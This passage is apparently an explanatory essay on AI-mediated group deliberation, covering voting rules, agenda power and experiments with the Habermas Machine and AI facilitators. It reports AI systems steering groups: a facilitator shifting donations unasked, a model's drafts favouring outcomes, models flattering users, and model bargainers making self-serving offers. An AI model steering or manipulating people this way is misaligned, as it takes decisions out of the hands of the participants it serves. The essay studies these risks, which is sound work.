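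A smaller sample may be enough. The researchers had GPT-5 mini play 100 participants with different backgrounds and write a draft for each, on six political topics. They gave each voting rule only 20 participants and 20 drafts, then calculated the smallest ε at which the winner would escape a veto when all 100 participants were counted. For a veto-based rule, this ε averaged at most 0.0014 on every topic. For Schulze, it averaged 0.0108 on abortion, its worst topic. That is higher but still small, so cases like the insult seem to be rare in this simulation. Choosing the draft with the most first-place rankings did worse than picking one at random.

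### When the drafts or the predictions are skewed

The veto core compares a draft with the other drafts the model writes, so the developer's prompt can determine who holds the veto. In a variant of the earlier example, all thirty neighbours prefer full closure and all ten shopkeepers prefer Saturdays only. The shopkeepers can block full closure if more than 75% of the drafts propose Saturdays, and the neighbours can block the Saturday plan if more than 25% propose full closure.

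| Drafts for full closure | Drafts for Saturdays only | What the veto core rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Full closure |
| 75% | 25% | Saturdays only |
| 95% | 5% | Saturdays only |

Everyone's opinions are the same in every row. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* acknowledges that participants must find the supply of drafts broadly acceptable. It suggests, among other options, writing each draft from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen participant, which would produce the middle row. The majority gets its way there, as it would in an ordinary vote, even though the method seems fair. The veto helps a minority when the supply contains plenty of drafts it can accept, but it may not help at all when there are only two plans.

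Having a model write the final statement directly gives no such protection, and it can go wrong when participants differ from the general public. In the same simulation, the researchers repeated the abortion test with conservative participants only. Lower numbers are better:

| Source of the statement | Mixed participants | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model told the topic, with the twenty participants' backgrounds | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
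| Model told the topic, with the twenty drafts | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Draft picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

When the participants were conservatives, two of the three model-written statements were easier to block than a random draft. The result was most extreme on abortion. On healthcare, however, the model that knew only the topic did slightly better with conservatives than with the mixed group. Since GPT-5 mini also simulated the participants, the test can't show how real conservatives would have voted.

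Predicted votes can undermine a guarantee of representation even when there are good drafts to choose from. On Remesh, a model fills in missing votes, so any such guarantee rests partly on predictions. In 2025 *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* called generative social choice the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. The mathematics behind those guarantees can be verified, but it assumes that the model's answers are correct.

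Fish and colleagues therefore recommend a check for high-stakes decisions. Participants vote on one another's statements as well as the model's list, and the convener adopts the list only if none of those statements gives a large enough group a valid complaint. With a list of four, each of the forty residents would vote on 44 short texts, perhaps taking an hour. Because the check uses real votes, it would detect a list that rests on bad predictions, but not one that misses a compromise none of the forty thought of writing down.

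## How much power lies in choosing which options are put to a vote?

Voters can only choose among the options on the ballot, so whoever writes the ballot has influence even without a vote. This influence, called agenda power, comes from deciding which options people vote on and in what order. The classic research, from the 1970s, covers committees, legislatures and local referendums. It implies that, under some conditions, a chair can get her favourite result even though members are free to vote against it.

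### Three members, three orders

Suppose the council leaves the shopping street to a committee of three, who rank the options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Full closure | Weekend closure | No closure |
| Parent | Weekend closure | No closure | Full closure |
| Shopkeeper | No closure | Full closure | Weekend closure |

The shopkeeper ranks weekend closure last because she sells most at weekends and, if the cars have to go, would rather have the trees and café tables that come with a full closure. In head-to-head votes, full closure beats weekend closure, weekend closure beats no closure, and no closure beats full closure, each by 2 to 1.

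The chair has the committee vote on two options, then puts the winner against the third.

| First vote | Option held back | Result if members vote for what they prefer each time | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or weekend | No closure | No closure | Weekend closure |
| Weekend or none | Full closure | Full closure | No closure |
| None or full | Weekend closure | Weekend closure | Full closure |

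When members don't look ahead, the option the chair holds back for the second vote always wins. When they do, the cyclist in the first row sees that full closure would lose the second vote, so she votes for the weekend closure in the first. The chair then needs a different order, but can still get any of the three results.

She could also decide the winner by leaving one option off the ballot. If she leaves out the weekend closure, "no closure" wins. If she leaves out "no closure", full closure wins, and if she leaves out full closure, the weekend closure wins. The Habermas Machine compares its finalists all at once, so the order of votes cannot affect the result, but the choice of finalists still can.

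A cycle like this can't arise if the options lie on a line and each member has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains that, with an odd number of members, the median member's favourite then beats every other option. The street options run from open to closed, but the shopkeeper prefers both ends to the middle.

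### A path to a plan that nobody wants

Most plans vary in more than one way. The street could close for more or fewer hours and have more or fewer disabled parking bays, so each plan is a point on a plane. Each member prefers plans closer to their own ideal point. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that a series of majority votes can then lead from almost any plan to almost any other, including one that every member likes less than the starting point.

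It takes only three votes in this example, where members weigh an hour of closure and a parking bay equally:

| Plan | Distance from A's ideal (3 hours, 2 bays) | Distance from B's ideal (9 hours, 2 bays) | Distance from C's ideal (6 hours, 7 bays) | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 6 hours a day, 4 bays | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | |
| 6 hours, 1 bay | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | A and B |
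| 1 hour, 4 bays | 2.8 | 8.2 | 5.8 | A and C |
| 11 hours, 9 bays | 10.6 | 7.3 | 5.4 | B and C |

A majority supported every step, and all three members ended up further from their ideals than when they began.

The 1976 result requires a chair who knows everyone's preferences and members who vote for the better of the two plans in front of them without thinking about later votes. It does not hold if members' ideal plans are perfectly balanced, with one in the centre and the rest in pairs on exactly opposite sides of it, but such balance is extremely unlikely. The result assumed that preferences depend on distance from a member's ideal plan. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to almost any continuous preferences.

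Even so, reaching an extreme plan may take many votes. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideals on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches all the median lines. According to Miller, one vote can move the plan away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. The radius is about 1.7 in the example, so the limit is about 3.4 per vote. A group with nearly balanced ideals has a tiny yolk, so a chair who wanted an extreme plan would need a long series of votes that swung from one side to the other. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre than away from it.

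### Take it or leave it

A proposer who can put only one proposal to a vote can still have a lot of power if the alternative is bad enough for voters. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and asks voters to approve one figure. If they refuse, a fixed fallback budget takes effect.

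Suppose a council officer wants the street closed for as many hours a week as possible, and the median resident wants 20. If the street stays fully open after a "no" vote, the officer can get 40 hours, because 40 and 0 are equally far from 20. If the street already closes for 10 hours, she can get only 30. If it already closes for 20, a longer closure can't win a majority.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one. Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test in Oregon, where the budget a school district fell back on if voters rejected its proposal depended on what it had spent in 1916. Their model predicted that districts with low spending in 1916 would later spend more, other things being equal.

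The model assumes a single vote, a fallback that the proposer can't change, and a proposer who knows the voters' preferences and has no competitors. The result would not hold with competing proposers, because the median resident could reject 40 hours and wait for somebody to propose 20.

### A proposer who reacts to each vote

Looking ahead to later votes should protect voters from the kind of path McKelvey described. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that it limits a chair who must fix the whole sequence of proposals in advance. But *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that this line of research considered only one type of agenda, and that other common parliamentary types give the chair more influence.

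Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, let the chair choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Here is one of their examples with street plans in place of letters. The chair prefers full closure, then weekend closure, then a one-way street, and least of all the street as it is now. She has no vote, and the three members rank the plans like this:

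| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As now | Full | Weekend | One-way |
| 2 | Weekend | One-way | As now | Full |
| 3 | One-way | As now | Full | Weekend |

All three would rather keep the street as it is than close it completely. The chair still gets full closure in three rounds of voting by proposing the one-way street, then the weekend closure, then full closure.

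This follows from working backwards from the last round, when the chair will propose her favourite among the plans that can beat the current one. That is the one-way street if nothing has changed, the weekend closure if the street is one-way, and full closure if the weekend plan is in place. The same reasoning for the earlier rounds shows that accepting the one-way street in round one leads to full closure, while rejecting it leads to the weekend closure. Members 1 and 3 prefer full closure to the weekend closure, so they vote for the one-way street, even though member 1 likes that plan least.

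The two could promise each other to refuse everything. But if the street were still unchanged in the last round, member 3 would prefer the one-way street and break the promise.

Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every plan except the chair's favourite, there is another plan that both she and a majority prefer. They proved that, given enough rounds, the chair gets her favourite from any starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. If the number of plans is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, one round fewer than the number of plans is enough. With a continuous range of plans, she gets as close to her favourite as she likes, given enough rounds.

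In the standard distance-based model, decisions with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable. The same is true of decisions in which the chair can shift money or other benefits between members, even if she needs more than a simple majority, as long as no single member has a veto. When she can shift benefits this way, three rounds are enough for any threshold up to two-thirds.

The theorem also assumes that only the chair can make proposals and that everyone knows far enough ahead when voting will end. If voting could go on indefinitely, the chair in the example would get only the one-way street, because members couldn't trust her to stop at a plan they liked.

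### Committees with real members

The economist Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose its aircraft. Earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, members disagreed strongly, and a single meeting would decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that controlling the agenda alone can sometimes be enough to determine a group's decision, though they did not yet know how wide a range of cases this applied to.

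In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy ran a laboratory experiment where a chair chose the order in which a committee voted on a known list of proposals. Chairs used this power to benefit themselves. The other members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

### When a model writes the drafts

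An AI mediator fits two of the theory's assumptions better than a human chair does, that the proposer knows what everyone wants and can come up with any plan. The Habermas Machine already predicts everyone's rankings of 16 drafts, and a model could write 16,000. Better predictions would help a take-it-or-leave-it proposer ask for more. An officer who knew only that the median resident wanted between 15 and 20 hours could safely ask for only 30. If she knew the figure was 20, she could ask for 40. But if the predictions are wrong, she may lose the vote.

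The theory also assumes that the proposer prefers a particular outcome, but an AI mediator may not. Briman and colleagues assume that their mediator knows every participant's ideal, but it uses this knowledge to aim for a compromise between two coalitions and doesn't plan beyond the next merger. But a model can have agenda power without a goal. If several plans would pass and the model habitually writes the cautious one, residents get that plan, just as they would from a cautious chair. Parisi and colleagues' facilitator shifted donations although nobody had asked it to. A convener could also add a preferred outcome to the prompt.

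Other design features give members more power, each by breaking a different assumption:

| Design feature | Assumption it breaks | Power that the model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Members compare several drafts at once | They vote on one proposal at a time | It writes all the drafts |
| Members write critiques | They can only vote yes or no | It decides how to use the critiques |
| Members put their own texts on the ballot | There is only one proposer | Its drafts may still be better written |
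| Every member must agree | No single member has a veto | It decides which deals members can accept |
| Members decide when to stop | Everyone knows which round is the last | It writes the next draft |

Putting several drafts to a vote helps only if they differ enough. If the model writes five plans that close the street for between 30 and 40 hours, the median resident, who wants 20 hours, can do no better than 30. Blair and Larson argue that model-written statements can reduce organisers' agenda-setting power, because participants no longer have to choose from a preset list. An organiser who would have written that list does lose power, but part of it passes to the model's developer and whoever writes the prompt.

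Critiques are a weaker safeguard than they seem. They let members ask for something new, but they also give the model more information about what will pass. In the Habermas Machine's final step, participants choose between the first winner and a revised draft, which resembles a single round of the procedure that Ali and colleagues studied. If the model had a favourite outcome and remained the only proposer, adding a fixed number of rounds would bring the process closer to the conditions of their theorem, even though it might look more democratic.

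Voters in all these models can already reject a proposal by majority vote, so giving them that right breaks none of the assumptions. Its value depends on what happens if the proposal is rejected. Under unanimity, nobody has to accept a result they like less than the starting point, but the group may fail to reach an agreement. The proportional veto core falls between majority rule and unanimity.

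### Models as proposers

Few formal studies treat AI systems as proposers. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory to track how decision-making power shifts as AI takes on more roles, but it models coalitions and not who writes the options. In *Propose or Vote* (2025), the AI is an extra voter, added when needed to keep the number of participants odd. Each member chooses whether to propose or vote. In the only equilibrium, the median member proposes their own favourite option and everyone else votes. Letting any member propose therefore restores the median member's preferred outcome, which Romer and Rosenthal's monopoly proposer could avoid.

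The closest experiment is by a different Ali. Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one model represent three groups, each with instructions to get as many points as possible for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and a single "no" vote sent all three to a fallback. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
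|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

Romer and Rosenthal's proposer would have picked the plan worth 57 to it, the most it could get that everyone would accept. The model proposed one worth 77, which was vetoed, and got 41. In 60 games, Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model well behind today's best, made only 6 proposals that would have benefited everyone. When the display also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, the model made 31 such proposals, about as many as random choice would have produced. A stronger model might predict the veto, but it could then offer the others just enough to win their votes.

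In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all 15 at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. The players were models bargaining for points, so the numbers may not apply to residents or to a mediator instructed to find agreement. But in all 60 Qwen games, the representative who stood to lose had requested a plan that would benefit all three groups. A rule that automatically put members' requests on the ballot would have let the groups vote on that plan in every game.

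## Do people change their opinions after AI mediation, and does the model cause it?

The theory of agenda power treats members' preferences as fixed, but residents who rank drafts about the shopping street may change their minds as they do so. A tool that changes people's opinions can influence the outcome without controlling the ballot. The fullest data on this come from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which participants rated how far they agreed with positions such as "Taxes are too high" just before and just after an hour-long session on three questions.

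### How far opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group's members on one side minus the percentage on the other. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and unanimity scores 100, so each switch to the majority's side adds 40 points. The average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups. A rise of eight points is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set, with similar increases in the other two.

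In 60.3% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed, and in 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. But in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement as the best expression of their current view, rather than their own original text, which averaged only 65 words. Many must have seen the group statement as a better wording of something they already believed.

In a separate set of 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions but got no group statement. Agreement fell by 0.5 points, which is well within chance, so learning what the others think doesn't explain the convergence. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) also suggests that reading alone has little effect. Its participants read three messages from their peers, and on average their opinions became only slightly more balanced.

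But these comparison groups also wrote no critiques and could not answer one another, so they are a poor substitute for an ordinary conversation. People who talk can converge without AI. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss a policy by text chat. In the groups without AI, the gap between the two members who disagreed most shrank by 0.37 or 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, depending on what the members had done beforehand.

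A human mediator may have the same effect as the machine. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred a human mediator's statement, and they suggest that mediation itself may be responsible. However, participants read one statement from each source in every round, so the machine's text could have influenced them even when the group preferred the human's.

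The ratings also can't show whether the changes lasted, because participants gave them straight after the session. In *Beyond argumentation*, people initially moderated their positions after one-to-one dialogues in which an AI questioned them about their views, but the results a month later were mixed.

### Majorities grew more often than minorities

The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of the Habermas Machine's rounds, and the initial minority grew in 20% to 26%. The shift toward the majority is larger than the gap between these figures, because the minority would grow more often if people switched sides at random. If four of five residents want a street closed and each of the five is equally likely to switch, four out of five switches will shrink the majority.

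One possible reason is that the statements leaned towards the majority and moved people's opinions in that direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no significant link. Another possible reason is that a lone opponent learns from a group statement that the others disagree. That may be enough to make the person reconsider or give in, and the ratings look the same in both cases.

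### Five questions in the virtual assembly

Agreement can grow within groups without opinions shifting in a common direction, since one group could unite behind a policy while another unites against it. To look for a common shift, Tessler and colleagues recruited a demographically representative sample of 200 people from the UK for an online citizens' assembly. Participants met for three weekly sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony.

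On five questions, participants in general moved the same way:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum (P < 0.001) and weaker for the other three (P < 0.05). With nine questions, there is a 37% chance that at least one would reach P < 0.05 by luck. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that change could be due to chance.

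On asylum, a moderate shift of 12 points raised support from a minority to a narrow majority. If an assembly like this advised a government, its recommendation could depend on whether it voted before or after the session.

Tessler and colleagues see the common shifts as possible support for Habermas's idea that free debate leads people to a shared position. A biased model could produce the same pattern. Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left, while the fifth concerned national pride, which is more often a cause of the right.

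### Could a slanted model escape the test?

To test for slant, Tessler and colleagues reused their axis from "disagree" to "agree". For each group and question, they calculated the share of the machine's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, then checked whether groups with a higher share moved further towards agreement. The estimated link was positive but not significant (b = 0.11, P = 0.15), and they concluded that bias in the model did not drive the common shifts.

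The test works only if the slant differs between groups. Suppose four groups of residents discuss closing the shopping street, that the model favours closure in all of them, and that without this slant nobody would have moved:

| Group | Statements on the side of closure | Net movement towards closure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 10 points |
| B | 75% | 20 points |
| C | 85% | 10 points |
| D | 85% | 20 points |

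The groups with 75% and those with 85% both moved by 15 points on average, so the correlation is zero even though the slant caused all the movement. All four groups were exposed to nearly the same amount of slant, and other influences on how far they moved hid the effect of the small difference. This could plausibly have happened in the assembly, because every group used the same model. Comparing questions could reveal a slant that varied between them, but nine questions are too few for a sensitive test.

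Even where the slant varies, the test could miss it. The position of a participant's text on the axis explained only 41% of the variation in the participants' own ratings, and random error in this measure pulls an estimated link towards zero. A statement could also sit in the middle of the axis while giving the best argument for one side and a weak one for the other.

The lack of a significant link also doesn't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.25, so the data are compatible with no link and with one twice as strong as the estimate. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues repeat that they found no statistical relationship, but acknowledge that it is difficult to make sure a model's errors don't bias its statements in subtle ways.

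### The missing control arm

The assembly had no control arm, a set of groups that discuss the same nine questions without the machine. The best design would randomly assign groups either to the machine or to human mediators who follow the same steps, with private opinions, a group statement, critiques and a revision. If support for reducing the prison population rose by 15 points in both arms, a slant in the model would not be needed to explain the rise. If it rose by 15 points with the machine and by 5 with the human mediators, the 10-point difference would be due to something about the machine. The study would need many mediators so that their own slants roughly cancelled out. A further arm, in which people only answer the survey twice, would show changes caused by something other than mediation, such as a prison scandal in that week's news.

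The results from groups that only read one another's opinions show whether members converged, but not which way people would have moved on prisons or asylum without the machine.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, some participants spent seven minutes before the group discussions with a chatbot that asked them about their assumptions and about how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, or watched an unrelated video. By the end, participants had on average moved against police use of live facial recognition by 0.34 points and against work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, by 0.33. Comparing the three arms gives little reason to attribute these shifts to the chatbot, because opinions moved in the same direction in all of them, and the average individual change was 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 after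 solitary writing and 0.79 after the video.

The chatbot affected when people changed their minds. In the seven minutes before the discussion, 30.1% of its users changed their rating, compared with 17.4% of those who watched the video, but the video group caught up during the discussion. A researcher who stopped measuring before the discussion would have attributed to the chatbot changes that would have happened without it.

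These findings show that separate groups can move in the same direction without any AI, so the common shifts in the assembly are not in themselves a sign that the Habermas Machine is slanted. They don't rule out slant, though, because Li and colleagues instructed their chatbot to stay neutral and only ask questions, and unlike the Habermas Machine, it never wrote a statement for the group.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

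People can give even an unslanted statement more weight than it deserves. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg published a letter about this problem in the journal *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Research, they call for more research into how seeing the machine as objective affects the outcome. In *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, mattdpearce quotes them as writing that "changes to the model parameters would shift which statements are selected as most representative". A resident who thinks the winning draft is simply what the group believes has little reason to resist it, but may become more sceptical on learning that another voting rule might have picked a different draft.

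The experiments do not rule out this explanation, because participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements and no arm attributed the same text to a human. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion. That impression may be accurate, but it could also make people less critical of the statements.

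Tessler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the letter. Their 2026 paper doesn't cite it and discusses the opposite risk, that people will distrust a good result because an algorithm produced it. The paper's proposed remedies, such as explaining how the system works and letting people correct their predicted rankings, would help with both problems.

Evidence from one-to-one conversations suggests that perceived neutrality makes a tool more persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic claim that they believed but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed the model to change participants' minds while remaining truthful. Agreement with the claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who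 saw no warning. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, next to a photo of OpenAI's head with a politician from the other side.

The people who had read the warning also wrote more and argued more with the model. Trust therefore accounts for part of the effect, but nearly three-quarters of it remained after a fairly blunt warning that questioned the model's neutrality. If mediation works similarly, the concern about objectivity is justified but can't explain all the opinion change.

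### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

Evidence that a tool changed people's minds doesn't show whether the change was bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a model's influence by comparing it with that of deliberative polls, which many people consider legitimate. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts with competing views, and then answers the survey again.

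Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals, ranging from a wealth tax to rules for chatbots, from four American deliberative polls. The polls were held between 2019 and 2023 and had 2,460 participants in total. The researchers then had 4,088 other Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, none of which were instructed to persuade. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

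About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, the average shifts tended to match those in the deliberative polls, both on general US policy (p = 0.02) and on rules for AI (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no significant match, but that group was only a third as large, so a real match would have been harder to detect. The six models did not differ significantly in their effects, although participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

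The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left it practically unchanged. Individual opinions also moved closer together in the polls but spread out slightly after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that models tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

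This yardstick has a clear advantage over asking whether a model moved people left or right, because people can agree on a fair process without agreeing on the answer. It also has weaknesses, several of which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. Polls go out of date, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. A model that led people to a better-informed view than a poll did would score badly for it.

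In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that they have to assume another random sample of citizens would have moved roughly the same way. They also warn that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments. They therefore don't want developers to aim for a perfect match, and they consider only a zero or negative correlation a cause for concern.

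A correlation also ignores any shift that is the same for every proposal. Suppose deliberation raises support for three street plans by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, and a chatbot raises it by 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The correlation is perfect, although the chatbot raised support for each plan by a full point more than deliberation did. A strong slant on one proposal out of 65 would barely change the correlation either. The benchmark can therefore reveal problems with a model, but a good score doesn't show that a town can safely use it to discuss one particular street.

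Cost is also an obstacle, since testing each new model takes thousands of participants. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users for routine checks and real people only when a result looks unusual. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* gives a reason not to rely on simulated users. It reports that language models were poor at imitating how real participants changed their minds, even when given those participants' traits and initial opinions.

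A council could make the comparison more directly by running a small deliberative poll on the shopping street alongside the AI-mediated groups and randomly assigning residents to one or the other. The poll would also serve as the control group that the virtual assembly lacked.

### What deliberately biased tools can do

When researchers build a slant into a model themselves, they know its direction. In 2024, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* reported that people who talked to a slanted chatbot were more likely to move towards its position than people who talked to a neutral one, sometimes against their own party's usual view. More recent work shows that a tool can have this effect without arguing with people.

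*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their own attitudes shifted towards the assistant's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

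Warnings did reduce the chatbot's influence in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, perhaps because people can argue with a chatbot, whereas with a writing assistant they produce the biased sentences themselves. A tool that helps residents phrase their letters to the council about the street may therefore change what they think as well as what they send, before mediation even begins. In the Habermas Machine study, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but this is weak evidence that nothing steered them, because people may not notice this kind of influence.

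### From one person to a group

These one-to-one results may overstate what an AI mediator can do. A chatbot can tailor every reply to one person and answer each objection, while a mediator has to write a single text for people who disagree. The shopkeeper can also criticise a slanted draft and rank it last. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, but found larger effects in interactive set-ups than in one-off messages, and in health than in politics. A mediator's statement about a political question is closer to the condition with smaller effects in both comparisons.

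A second listener can make people easier or harder to persuade. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants listened to an AI's argument alongside a second AI. They were more easily persuaded once the second AI had accepted the argument, but while it still disagreed, they were less easily persuaded than people who listened without it. A sceptical neighbour might therefore protect residents from a biased tool. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, however, residents never meet their neighbours. They see a statement written in the group's name, and a resident who doubts it may assume that everyone else has already accepted it.

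Groups also differ from individuals in how errors add up. If forty residents each talk to their own chatbot, most random errors cancel out, but one misleading sentence in a statement they all read can push them all the same way. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several developers added a directional bias when they drafted or improved texts on contested topics. Its mathematical model and simulations show that a social network can amplify such a bias until collective opinion shifts. Tessler and colleagues' plan for 1,000 residents, which merges the statements of 100 tables in stages, would use the same kind of model at every stage, so even a slight slant could enter three times before anyone reads the final text.

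## Do AI facilitators change what groups decide?

An AI facilitator, unlike the Habermas Machine, joins a live conversation while the members are still making up their minds. It can affect the decision by asking one person to speak, repeating one proposal and ignoring another, or filling up the chat. Three randomised experiments have measured what groups decide with an AI facilitator, and their results differ.

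### Dividing $7,200 in five minutes

Parisi and colleagues ran their charity experiment as two studies. In each of three rounds, a group of three people saw three charities from a list of nine. Working alone, each member divided a budget among the charities. The group then chatted for five minutes, and each member divided the budget again. The money was real, $7,200 in all, and groups that agreed more had more say over where it went.

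The first study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators, each with the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, compared two versions of a Gemini 2.5 Flash facilitator with no facilitator. One version summarised what members had said. The other looked for signs of trouble, such as a silent member or quick agreement without reasons, and usually responded with a question. Both versions had instructions not to introduce ideas of their own.

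| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Questioning facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the chat (0 to 100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after the chat | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Women's fund's share, compared with no facilitator | | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in messages per member | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
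| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The differences in agreement were not significant. At least half of the chats without a facilitator ended in complete agreement, which left little room for improvement.

The women's fund is the Global Fund for Women. An equal split among three charities gives each about 33 points, so a fall of 5.5 points is roughly a sixth of an equal share. The effect in money was small, because if every group had counted equally, the two shifts together would have cost the fund about $65 of the $6,281 that the second study paid out.

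### Could a repeated number move the money?

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the unusual splits the facilitators repeated became anchors for the group. The charities on which groups differed most also tended to have larger shifts. This fits their explanation, because groups that differ more produce more unusual proposals for the facilitators to repeat.

In one chat from the first study, a group had to divide money among two animal charities and one for orphans. One member proposed 40/40/20. Another had chosen 50/50/0, which left nothing for the orphans, but said "I can definitely change". Gemini restated both splits, later asked whether everyone would be comfortable with 50/50/0, and then asked the remaining members to confirm it. All three accepted. But all three had favoured the animals from the start, and one had offered to move to 50/50 before Gemini formally proposed it, so the group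 might have chosen that split without Gemini.

Anchoring also doesn't explain the direction of the main result very well. A repeated number can pull a group up as easily as down, so the women's fund would lose money on average only if the facilitators mostly repeated low figures for it. If anchoring were the cause, the summarising facilitator, whose job was to restate what people said, should also have had the larger effect. Its effect was smaller, at 3.8 points compared with 5.5, though the difference may be chance.

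Another possible explanation is that the questioning facilitator brought out doubts that members had kept to themselves. It stepped in most often when a group was agreeing without giving reasons. In a chat without a facilitator, one member who had given the women's fund nothing called it "too vague". If other people quietly felt the same, asking for their reasons would lead them to say so and lower the fund's share. That would be closer to ordinary deliberation than to anchoring. Researchers could test the anchoring explanation directly by having the software choose at random which member's split to repeat.

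### How strong is the evidence of steering?

The analysis by charity was exploratory and involved 18 comparisons, one for each pairing of nine charities with two facilitators. Chance alone could easily produce one result with p < 0.05 among that many, but the women's fund result, at p < 0.001, would survive a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

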